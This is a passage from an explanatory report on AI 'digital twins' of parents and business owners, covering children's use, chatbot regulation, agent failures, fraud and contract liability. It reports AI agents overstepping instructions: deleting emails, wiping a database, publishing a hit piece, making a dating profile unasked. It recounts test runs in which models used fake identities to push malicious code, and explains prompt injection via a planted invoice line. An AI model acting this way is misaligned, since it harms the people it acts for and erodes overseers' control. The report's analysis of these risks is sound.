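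Relatives can also suffer from a copy that none of them wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that users of the chatbot service Character.AI could talk to bots imitating Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who had died by suicide. Lawyers for his mother, who was suing the company, found several bots with his picture, including one that offered calls in an imitation of his voice, and said they were horrified. The company acknowledged that the bots broke its rules and said it was removing them. A mother's private twin is very different, but it requires her to collect the same kinds of material in one place, where someone else might get hold of it.

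### What is known about children

Studies summarised by Voinea and colleagues in 2025 found that AI companions can make users feel heard and less lonely, which gives parents some reason for hope. The studies also found that users come to feel less close to a companion if they doubt its credibility or worry about their privacy. A teenager who believes that his mother reads the chats may therefore soon stop confiding in her twin.

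But those studies concern companion chatbots, not twins of living parents, so they can't show whether a young child would find a parent's twin comforting or confusing, or whether using one would make the child miss the parent more or less. Baldeo's account covers one teenager and comes from the person who built the chatbot. This evidence gives no basis for telling the bakery owner that a twin would be good for her daughter, or for saying with confidence that it would harm the girl.

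The wider evidence on children is also limited. An essay in After Babel argues that nobody yet knows how social AI companions will affect children's emotional development, and that the industry's record gives parents little reason to trust it. Several US families have filed wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies, alleging that their chatbots urged teenagers towards suicide. Those cases involve commercial companions, but a parent's twin may run on similar models and could fail in similar ways.

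In ParentMap, a clinician worries that children will learn to expect friends who always agree with them, but also describes a patient whom a chatbot seems to have helped. The girl, who had severe anxiety, couldn't leave a controlling boyfriend despite support from her parents and the clinician. She says a secret AI companion was what finally got her to leave. This is one girl's explanation of a complicated decision, and she may have been ready to leave anyway. If the secrecy helped, a twin of her mother might not have worked, because the girl could have assumed that her mother would hear about their conversations.

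A twin might also influence a child more than an ordinary chatbot does, because the child associates it with a parent's authority. Voinea and colleagues, writing mainly about twins of the dead, argue that people form their values partly through close relationships, so a twin of someone important to them could affect how they see themselves. A child whose parent is alive can at least ask the parent, "Did you mean that?" The mother should expect such questions when she gets home, and the twin's log would help her answer them.

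### Do the rules on companion chatbots apply?

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mainly with companies in mind. California's law, as passed in 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A twin built to keep a boy company while his mother travels could well fit that definition.

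The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI and, by default, suggest a break at least every three hours. With a custom GPT, the operator would most naturally be OpenAI, not the mother, though OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose assistant isn't a companion chatbot. If the mother ran the twin on her own computer with a freely downloadable model, there might be no company to hold responsible. A court could conceivably treat her as the operator, but that would be an awkward reading of a law that refers to platforms and users.

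European law separates personal from business use more explicitly. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also places duties on deployers, the people who use a system, but exempts individuals whose use is purely personal. EU data-protection law has a similar exemption for household activities, although the company that supplies the software must still comply. The bakery owner could lose both exemptions if the twin that helps her son with chemistry also answers the bakery's customers, which is another reason to keep a family twin separate from a business one.

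A parent's private twin may therefore talk to a child without the safeguards that a commercial companion must have. The mother can copy the most useful ones herself by having the twin remind her son that it is software, suggest breaks, and, whenever he mentions self-harm, give him a crisis line's number and tell him to fetch his father.

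## What goes wrong when a twin acts without reliable oversight?

A twin can remind a teenager that it is software and still promise him something his mother never agreed to. At the bakery, it could make a café a promise the owner hadn't approved, and she might not find out until she got home. Few twins have had the power to act unattended, so there is hardly any record of one failing this way. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and from personal AI agents, which can use someone's accounts but don't imitate the person.

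Several of the incidents in 2026 involved OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger built to help manage his digital life. Users connect it to other applications so that it can manage calendars, shop online, read files and send emails and WhatsApp messages (Fortune, 2026). The bakery's twin would need much of the same access.

### Instructions that fail to hold

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, though the AI Incident Database's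 *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction to wait when the software compacted the session. When a long session fills the model's context window, the software replaces earlier text with something shorter so the session can continue. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this. The agent's access to the mailbox didn't depend on the conversation, so it could still delete emails.

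She had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox without trouble. She called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*), but it is an easy one to make. A bakery owner who tests her twin on a quiet afternoon's email would learn nothing about compaction, because so few messages wouldn't trigger it.

An agent can also follow its instructions but misread the situation. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, used a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, the agent hit a login problem while working in a test copy of the company's systems. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test copy. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the deletion wiped the live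 database, including three months of reservations, in about nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data from separate backups, but the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway said the agent had an access token with full permissions and used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before a deletion.

Both agents wrote apologies. OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved her rule to memory and that "It won't happen again". Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed. A model generates such a statement afterwards from whatever record it has, so the statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted and is not a reliable promise.

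An agent with broad enough permission can go wrong without breaking any clear limit. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

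In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the agent's operator as saying that he told the agent to blog often and did not review the hit piece. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions included a crude rule against being unpleasant, but also the line "Don't stand down". Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an AI.

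An owner who tells her twin to "answer our online reviews" gives it similar permission. If the twin insulted a customer, the insult would appear under the owner's name, whereas Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous.

### Instructions from strangers

A language model receives its owner's instructions and other people's messages as text in the same prompt. Developers mark who wrote each part, and models mostly follow the markings, but an outsider can sometimes write a passage that the model treats as an order. Engineers call this prompt injection. At the bakery, an invoice might contain a sentence telling the twin that the owner has already approved the supplier's new bank details. A human clerk would find that sentence odd, but the sender could also hide it so that the twin reads it and a clerk might never see it.

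People talked Claudius into giving away its stock, and a shrewder agent could have refused. Prompt injection may work without any persuasion, because the twin treats a stranger's text as if its owner had written it.

A twin is an attractive target for attackers because its job includes reading messages from strangers, which can contain instructions planted to manipulate it. Such an instruction could make the twin pay someone or reveal something from its archive of the owner's private correspondence. If the twin can only draft replies for a person to send, the damage is limited to a bad draft, which that person might catch.

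A twin may also receive malicious instructions from another AI. In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent planted malicious instructions where it judged that other AI systems might find and follow them, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI found that the most serious attempts in the test failed.

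### When staff expect a synthetic boss

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes, synthetic video and audio imitating real people. The employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million). In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore transferred about US$499,000 after a video call with a fake chief executive, though the police recovered that money.

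The victims of both frauds thought they were talking to real people, and neither fraud exploited a company's own twin. A visible flaw in the video might have alerted them, but such flaws are a much weaker warning once a company has a twin. Suppose the bakery owner's twin phones the head baker in her voice four times a day for two weeks, and a fraudster with a copy of the voice phones once. Any synthetic call in her voice would have been a fraud before she had a twin, but now only one in 57 is, and the head baker is used to saying yes to the others.

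The twin's faults also make the fraudster harder to detect. If the caller doesn't remember yesterday's conversation or uses a phrase the owner never would, the head baker may assume the twin has made a mistake.

People who never made a twin can also be impersonated. On MoltMatch, a dating site where AI agents flirt on behalf of their users, the third most popular profile on one version of the site used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries reporting by the news agency AFP, reports that she had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. An academic told AFP that a human had probably connected an agent to a fake social-media account with her pictures. Because AI agents do all the talking on the site, users have no reason to suspect a fake profile when its messages sound artificial.

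### Trust that belongs to the owner

People may trust the real twin too much as well. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that someone who consults a colleague's twin is trusting the colleague through a model. Most tools against over-reliance on AI are designed for users who have no personal relationship with the system. One such tool makes people think a question through before they accept the machine's answer. Doubting a twin is socially harder. A new driver at the bakery may not want to query an answer about a café's credit, because it feels like querying the owner.

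The aim is to rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies, which researchers call trust calibration. This is difficult with a twin because it can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another while sounding equally like the owner on both. If it is right about every back door and delivery time, the staff will believe it about credit too. They may also assume it has the authority to grant credit, which depends on what the owner has permitted, not on how much the twin knows.

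Telling people that they are dealing with a twin solves only part of this problem. Andersson and Elmqvist want the twin to show whether it is passing on something the person wrote or inferring what the person might think. Bonagiri and colleagues add that a message signed by Maya, one labelled as her twin's, and one that the twin drafted and she approved are different social acts. A café manager who mistakes the twin's message for one signed by Maya may rely on a promise that Maya never considered.

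The best documented example from a real twin is still the one where Ladjevardian's twin falsely said that a chat was private. A visitor would reasonably expect the head of the company to know whether chats were private, and might have confided something as a result.

People may also trust a twin too little. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reviews evidence that people sometimes follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm, and sometimes reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Andersson and Elmqvist cite design workshops by Hu and colleagues in which closer imitation of a manager seemed likely to unsettle people. The Zapier employees marked down answers they thought a chatbot had written. The head baker might therefore ignore the twin's correct warning that flour is about to run out.

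### A twin that no longer fits the business

A twin that matches its owner well on the day she leaves can get worse if circumstances change and it doesn't adapt. Suppose she lets one café pay late because she trusts its manager. If the café changes hands in her first week away, the twin may go on extending credit to a stranger.

Bonagiri and colleagues describe a related fault that ordinary testing can miss. A system may predict that a patient will miss appointments and attribute this to low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport. The prediction is accurate until the transport improves. The bakery's twin might likewise learn that the owner always pays a certain mill early, when she was only helping the miller through a bad year. Its predictions would match her past decisions perfectly, but it would keep paying early after she no longer had a reason to.

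A twin that updates itself can also change in ways its owner doesn't notice. OpenClaw keeps its agent's personality in a text file, the "soul document", whose default text includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file and the agent altered or added the rest, in which case the agent's own edits may have shaped the character that attacked him. Although Rathbun was not a twin, a twin with a similar memory file could record one generous refund as a general policy and apply it to every later complaint.

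No published case tracks an executive's twin long enough to measure how quickly it goes out of date. A two-week absence is probably safe for most of the bakery's routines, but six months would give prices, staff and customers much more time to change.

### Finding out too late

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. He later discovered that the agent had made him a dating profile on MoltMatch and was screening potential dates. The profile praised him for taking people on midnight rides to see the city lights, and he told AFP that it "doesn't really show who I actually am". Nobody had matched with him, so the harm was limited to some embarrassment. If the agent had arranged a date, another person could have turned up before Luo knew about it.

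The harm grows as other people act on what the twin has done. An owner who hears within an hour that her twin has promised a café 400 rolls can apologise and withdraw the offer, but after a few days the café may be unable to find another supplier. Whether she must then honour the promise is partly a legal question.

Repeated mistakes also add up. If a twin misreads the price list and gives quotes to 15 customers a day, it will have misled about two of them after an hour and 45 after three days.

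Professionals can be slow to notice as well. AISI ran its July test from the 25th to the 28th and discovered the agents' behaviour on the last day, when its security team spotted unusual data leaving its research systems. It contained the incident within about an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, October 2026) says the institute has since added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Rathbun's operator had less excuse, because he left the agent running for six days after it published the post.

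Some actions are too quick for a human to interrupt. Even an owner watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to understand what it was doing and stop it.

### Do capable models stay in scope?

AISI's test is the most detailed public evidence on this question. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times across seven models. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, across 10 of those runs.

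These actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The other five models took none.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to win the maintainer's approval and edited its earlier messages when someone challenged it in public. A human reviewer rejected the code. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. But the institute is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it treated them as part of a fictional exercise.

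OpenAI's explanation of its own model's two actions is more worrying for an owner. OpenAI said both actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. Unlike Yue's agent, which had lost the rule it broke, this agent appears to have had the instruction and acted against it while pursuing its task.

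Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 47,000. Comparing this rate with AISI's 8% is misleading because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic's runs were supposed to take place in a sealed environment, so most of its agents presumably had no way to reach a real target.

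The three models in Anthropic's incidents also differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest model, a research prototype, stopped by itself, although later than Anthropic would have liked. That could be a sign of progress, but three incidents are too few to show a trend.

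The bakery owner can't estimate from any of this how often her twin would fail. AISI asked its agents to hack something and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, whereas she would ask her twin to order flour with the safeguards on. A routine order gives an agent far less reason to look for a way around its limits than a difficult challenge does.

The bakery does resemble AISI's test in how the agent gets its access. AISI had given its agents access to the internet, so they didn't break out of anything, and the owner would give her twin access to her email and bank for equally good reasons. The twin could show the same tendency to finish the task, in a milder form. If flour is scarce and she has told the twin that no café may go without bread, it might get round a $500 limit by placing three orders of $400.

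The cases of Yue and Crane are closer to ordinary business use, but they can't show how often agents fail either, because people post about it when an agent deletes their inbox and nobody counts the days when it works correctly.

### Human deputies err and steal too

Human deputies also forget instructions, fall for fraud and sometimes steal money, which a twin has no use for. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that people judging AI delegation should ask "relative to what baseline". For the bakery, the baseline may be a closed shop or an exhausted head baker, and a twin that makes occasional mistakes could well be better than either.

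But a twin's mistakes may be harder to contain than a human delegate's. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that delegation between people is usually partial, open to challenge, and subject to some form of accountability. Even a careless temporary manager would need more than nine seconds to throw away three months of orders, and one who found the owner's instructions unclear would probably ask someone first.

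The same fault can affect many businesses at once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that if large numbers of people take advice from similar AI systems, their decisions may go wrong together. This would give criminals an advantage over twins that they don't have over human deputies. A con artist who works out how to fool one bakery manager has to start again with the next, but someone who finds a message that fools one twin can send it to every business using the same product.

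## Who is bound by what a twin does, and who is liable?

A business owner may have to honour a bad deal that her twin made, whether a fraudster fooled the twin or it made the mistake on its own. Suppose a bakery owner tells her twin never to agree to a flour contract worth more than $5,000. While she is away, her usual mill emails an offer of flour for $10,000, and the twin replies "Agreed" from her address. When she returns, she wants to cancel the contract.

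If a human manager had sent that email, an American court would apply the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. Software has a different legal position, but the manager's case helps explain the owner's arguments.

### If a human manager had agreed

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules. It summarises case law and isn't legislation, but American judges often follow it. A manager has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what the owner has said or done, that she wants him to take it. This manager knew about the $5,000 limit, so he had no actual authority to agree to $10,000.

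The contract could still bind the owner through apparent authority, but only if something she said or did led the mill to reasonably believe that the manager had authority. The manager's own assurances aren't enough to establish this.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a company that sold old railcars to a man whose cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, a firm that had given him an email address but didn't employ him. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in 2006 that the address didn't give him apparent authority to buy railcars for the firm. It reasoned that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

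In the other case, from 1917, an agent for Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals. The company had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers payment regardless, as was normal in the music business. A federal court in New York held that the singers had no reason to suspect that the company had set this limit.

The bakery owner's limit looks more like Edison's. If she had told the mill that her manager would handle the flour while she was away, and $10,000 was a plausible order for her bakery, the contract would probably bind her. But if the mill knew about the limit, it couldn't reasonably have believed the manager had authority to exceed it.

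Even if she had told the mill nothing, she could be liable under a rule called estoppel. The rule applies if she carelessly led the mill to believe the manager was acting for her, or if she knew the mill believed this and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The mill must also have relied on that belief and been worse off as a result, for example because it turned away another buyer.

She might also approve the contract after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. Under US law, she can do this by telling the mill she accepts or by acting as though she does, but she generally has to know the important facts first. If she learns the terms and then bakes with the flour, she has probably ratified the contract. She can't keep the flour while rejecting the price. If she doesn't want the contract, she should leave the flour alone and tell the mill promptly.

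### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, a legal agent must be a person, which includes a company but not a computer program. DeMott, a Duke University law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a program can't hold legal rights or owe obligations. US agency law treats it as an instrument of its user, like a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott says a user can't make that argument about a malfunctioning program, even if nobody anticipated the fault.

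The flour contract is probably harder for the owner to escape than if a manager had sent the email. The mill would have to show that a manager could speak for her, but an email from the twin counts as her own. The twin's $5,000 limit is then only a setting in her equipment, and a court would probably ask whether a reasonable miller would have read the email as an acceptance.

| What happened (US law) | If a manager agreed | If the twin agreed |
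|---|---|---|
| The usual mill didn't know about the limit | Probably binds her, through apparent authority | Probably binds her, because the email counts as hers |
| She had told the mill about the limit | Doesn't bind her unless she ratifies it | Probably doesn't bind her, because the mill knew she hadn't agreed to more |
| A new mill relied only on the bakery's email address | Probably doesn't bind her | Could well bind her |
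| She learned the facts and used the flour | Binds her through ratification | Probably binds her through her own conduct |

The difference between a manager and a twin is biggest when the mill has never dealt with the bakery. The bakery's owner could say that she never gave the mill any reason to trust her manager, as Recovery Express did about the man with its email address, but she can't easily say the same about a message from a tool she set up to send messages in her name.

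A twin might give authority to other people. If the head baker asks it whether he can spend $3,000 on a new mixer and it says yes, he may reasonably believe the owner wants him to buy one. Since the twin's message counts as hers, he could have actual authority to buy it. The same thing could happen in a large company with a twin of its chief executive. Kenny Pyle of SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, asked in 2026 whom an employee should follow if the twin and a manager disagree.

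DeMott wrote in 2006 about programs that followed fixed rules. Some legal scholars have since argued that sophisticated programs should count as legal agents, mainly to protect the people who use or deal with them. Others think the law can handle them as instruments. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law to AI agents directly. They want engineers to use it as a list of harms to prevent, partly by controlling the connections through which an AI agent reaches other software.

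Desai and Riedl found that one part of agency law, the duty of loyalty, is missing from computer science. Under the Restatement, a human manager mustn't take a benefit from a supplier or deal with the owner on behalf of the other side. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to respect similar duties. Such training could make a twin behave better, but it wouldn't give the owner anyone to sue. She can seek compensation from a human manager who ignores the $5,000 limit, because he has broken his duty to her, but a twin owes her no legal duty and has no money.

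Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling a legal agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. If he is right, the bakery owner could be answerable for a twin she can barely control in practice.

### Contracts that nobody has read

The owner can't escape the flour contract just because no human at the bakery read it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers contracts made by "electronic agents", its term for programs that act without human review. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, printed in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, provides that two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs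 were doing. A program and a person can also form one.

The Act's drafters reasoned that the user's intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. Their example was a computer that orders goods within set limits when stocks run low. The bakery's twin, however, exceeded its limit. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules. The owner could therefore argue that the Act never covered this order. The mill would reply that she chose the tool and that the mill could not see her settings. The mill's argument seems stronger.

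The Act protects people who deal with a twin more than it protects the twin's owner. If a café manager types 4,000 rolls instead of 400, and the twin gives him no chance to correct the error, he can cancel. He must report the mistake promptly, follow the bakery's reasonable instructions for any rolls he has received, and not have benefited from them. If the twin makes the error, the owner has no matching right under the Act and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is most likely to help when the other party had reason to know that something was wrong.

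Countries can also adopt the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, finalized in 2024. It applies only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide who an automated message is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who used the system to send it. An unexpected result doesn't change who the message is attributed to.

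The guide to the Model Law lists facts that could identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. At the bakery, all of these point to the owner (or to her company, if she has one), even if another firm runs the software. But the guide distinguishes attribution from liability. Article 7 attributes the acceptance to her, and each country's own law decides what she owes.

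Article 8, which is optional, could release her from an absurd contract. The mill couldn't rely on the twin's acceptance if two conditions were met:

- The owner couldn't reasonably have expected the twin to do what it did.
- The mill knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

A $10,000 contract at a normal price would probably fail the second condition, because the mill would have no reason to suspect a mistake. It would have reason to suspect one if a small bakery ordered 40,000 sacks. UNCITRAL's guide also applies Article 8 to errors caused by outside interference, so the article could cover an order that resulted from prompt injection. If the mill had hidden the injected instruction in its own invoice, it could hardly deny knowing that the order was unintended.

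Businesses may soon have standard wording for these problems. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, but their May 2026 version was still a working draft. Meanwhile, the bakery owner and the mill could agree that no flour contract above $5,000 is valid until she confirms it herself.

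### Whose knowledge counts?

A party's right to cancel a contract sometimes depends on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish if software made the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after it failed to make necessary changes to its systems, its software bought ether for customers from the trading firm B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

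Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had set out to profit from such errors. Neither side knew about the trades when its software made them, so the court asked whether B2C2's programmer had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept its offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The majority found that he hadn't, and the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the price.

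Knowledge is relevant from the time of programming until the contract forms, and the knowledge of whoever runs the program can count as well. Suppose a mill in Singapore lists flour at $2 a sack instead of $20, and the bakery's twin starts to order 500 sacks. If the owner sees the price before the contract forms, realises it is an error and lets the order go through, she can't rely on the twin's failure to detect it.

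The Singapore Court of Appeal based this approach on deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A court can trace such a program's output back to its programmer's reasons. A twin that runs on a language model may answer the same email differently on different days, and nobody writes a rule for each answer. The closest equivalent to B2C2's programmer is probably the owner who wrote the twin's instructions, but the court didn't have to decide that.

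### When a twin gives wrong information

An owner can be liable for what her twin tells people even if the twin never makes a contract. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ruled for a man whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was inaccurate and negligently made, and that he lost money by relying on it. The tribunal found it remarkable that Air Canada was, in effect, treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

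The damages were small, C$650.88 according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, and this small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes to avoid liability by blaming a twin.

When the café asked whether the bakery could supply 400 rolls on Saturday, the twin's "yes" could have completed a contract if both sides knew the usual price. If the terms were too vague for that, the café might still recover its losses in many US states by showing that it had reasonably relied on a promise. The owner may find it cheaper to bake the rolls than to dispute the claim. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers and kept testing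 the software.

It can be harder to hold the owner liable for harm outside a contract. Under the US Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A twin isn't an employee, so a customer it insulted or misled might have to show that the owner was careless in setting it up or supervising it. That could leave some victims worse off than if a human employee had harmed them.

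Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that something else caused the harm.

The owner may be able to recover some of her losses from the company that supplied the twin. The UNCITRAL Model Law leaves such claims to other rules, and the outcome would depend largely on the supplier's terms. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability, sometimes to the fees the customer has paid, which might cover very little of a $10,000 flour contract.

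### What an executive cannot hand over

Some duties can't be delegated, even to a human legal agent. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every company director must be a human being. Directors there also can't vote by proxy at board meetings, so a chief executive who sits on the board can't send a twin or a trusted colleague to vote in her place. Wasabi's marketing chief could present to the board by video because presenting doesn't involve voting.

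In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Software can't be one of the other directors, because it isn't a legal person. The Act also requires every director to exercise independent judgement. A director can take advice, including from a twin, but she must consider the matter herself before following it. Even a perfect prediction of her vote wouldn't satisfy this duty, because she wouldn't have made the judgement herself.

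UK directors can delegate ordinary work but must still supervise it. After the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995, the English High Court disqualified several of the bank's former directors from running companies because they had failed to supervise him properly. A director who gives a twin access to the company's money and then stops checking what the twin does could face a similar complaint. If the bakery owner is the only director of a UK company, she could let a twin reorder flour, but she would have to approve the annual accounts herself.

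Chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies also have to certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports personally. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, each must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. A twin could help an executive find errors in the report, but she still has to read it. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, don't let anyone else sign the certificate for her, even with a power of attorney. If she wilfully certifies a report that she knows doesn't meet the Act's requirements, she faces up to 20 years in prison.

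### A clone on an earnings call

Investors can sue under US securities law if a company makes a materially false statement with intent to deceive or, in most courts, with serious recklessness. In *Janus Capital Group v First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The court compared the maker to a speaker, who controls the content of a speech even when a speechwriter drafts it.

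When a clone reads remarks that the chief executive has approved, as Sam Sidhu's did for Customers Bank, the executive controls the words. A court would probably treat the statement as his and the company's, as if he had read it aloud.

These rules would be much harder to apply to a clone that answers analysts' questions. Suppose it says quarterly sales were $120 million when they were $100 million. The company put the clone on the call, so a court might well treat the answer as the company's statement. But nobody intended to deceive anyone, and the chief executive may not have known what the clone would say. Investors would probably have to argue that he was reckless to let a system that sometimes invents facts discuss the company's results. Their case would be stronger if the clone had given false figures in earlier tests, or if he heard the mistake and didn't correct it.

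A US rule called Regulation FD limits when public companies can give important unpublished information to selected investors or analysts. If a twin privately tells one shareholder unpublished sales figures, the company may have to publish them promptly once a senior official finds out. A twin that talks to outsiders should therefore have no access to such figures.

### Long absence, incapacity and death

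The bakery owner expects to be back in two weeks, but an accident could keep her away for months. A power of attorney lets someone else manage her affairs, but she can't give one to a twin. The US Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, defines the holder as a person. In England and Wales, the holder of a lasting power of attorney must be an adult or, for financial matters only, a trust corporation (a company authorised to manage other people's property).

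Under the US Restatement, a legal agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the owner has permanently lost the mental capacity to make the decisions concerned. The owner can prevent this with a durable power of attorney, a written document that keeps the authority in force. DeMott notes that every US jurisdiction now allows one. The owner must sign it while she still has capacity, so she should arrange it before she travels.

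She could give her husband a durable power of attorney and access to the twin. He would then have the legal authority, and he could use the twin to find documents or draft letters in his own name. This is probably the best way to use a twin during a long illness, because the person making the decisions would have a legal duty to the owner.

A principal's death ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, even under a durable power of attorney. A manager who hears that the owner has died knows he must stop making contracts for her, but a twin may keep ordering flour until somebody switches it off. The law is unclear on who would have to pay for those orders, since the twin is supposed to be the instrument of a user who no longer exists.

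The twin could also keep her suppliers from realising that anything has changed. Under the US Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends only when an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the legal agent is still authorised. The rule concerns human agents, but a miller who gets an email from the owner's address every week has good reason to keep delivering, so the owner's family should know how to turn the twin off.

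### Telling people they are dealing with a twin

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out its disclosure duties. As adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026, though later amendments may have changed the text or added transition periods. Providers must ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It is unlikely to be obvious when a twin copies its owner's voice and writes from her email address.

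The business that uses the twin has a separate duty to disclose that any deepfake it creates is artificial, and must do so by the time people first see or hear the deepfake. If this rule had covered the Customers Bank call, telling analysts after half an hour would have been too late. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small business such as the bakery.

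A narrower California law, in force since 2019, bans using an online bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot avoids liability. The owner could breach this law if her twin pretended to be her while selling bread to a café in California, but the law wouldn't apply if the twin told a driver which door to use.

Disclosing that a twin is an AI system doesn't cancel a contract it makes. If the twin's email to the mill had ended "sent by an AI system", the owner would still have been the one using it. The notice would help her more if it also stated the $5,000 limit, because the mill would then know what she had and hadn't agreed to.

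### Who owns an employee's twin?

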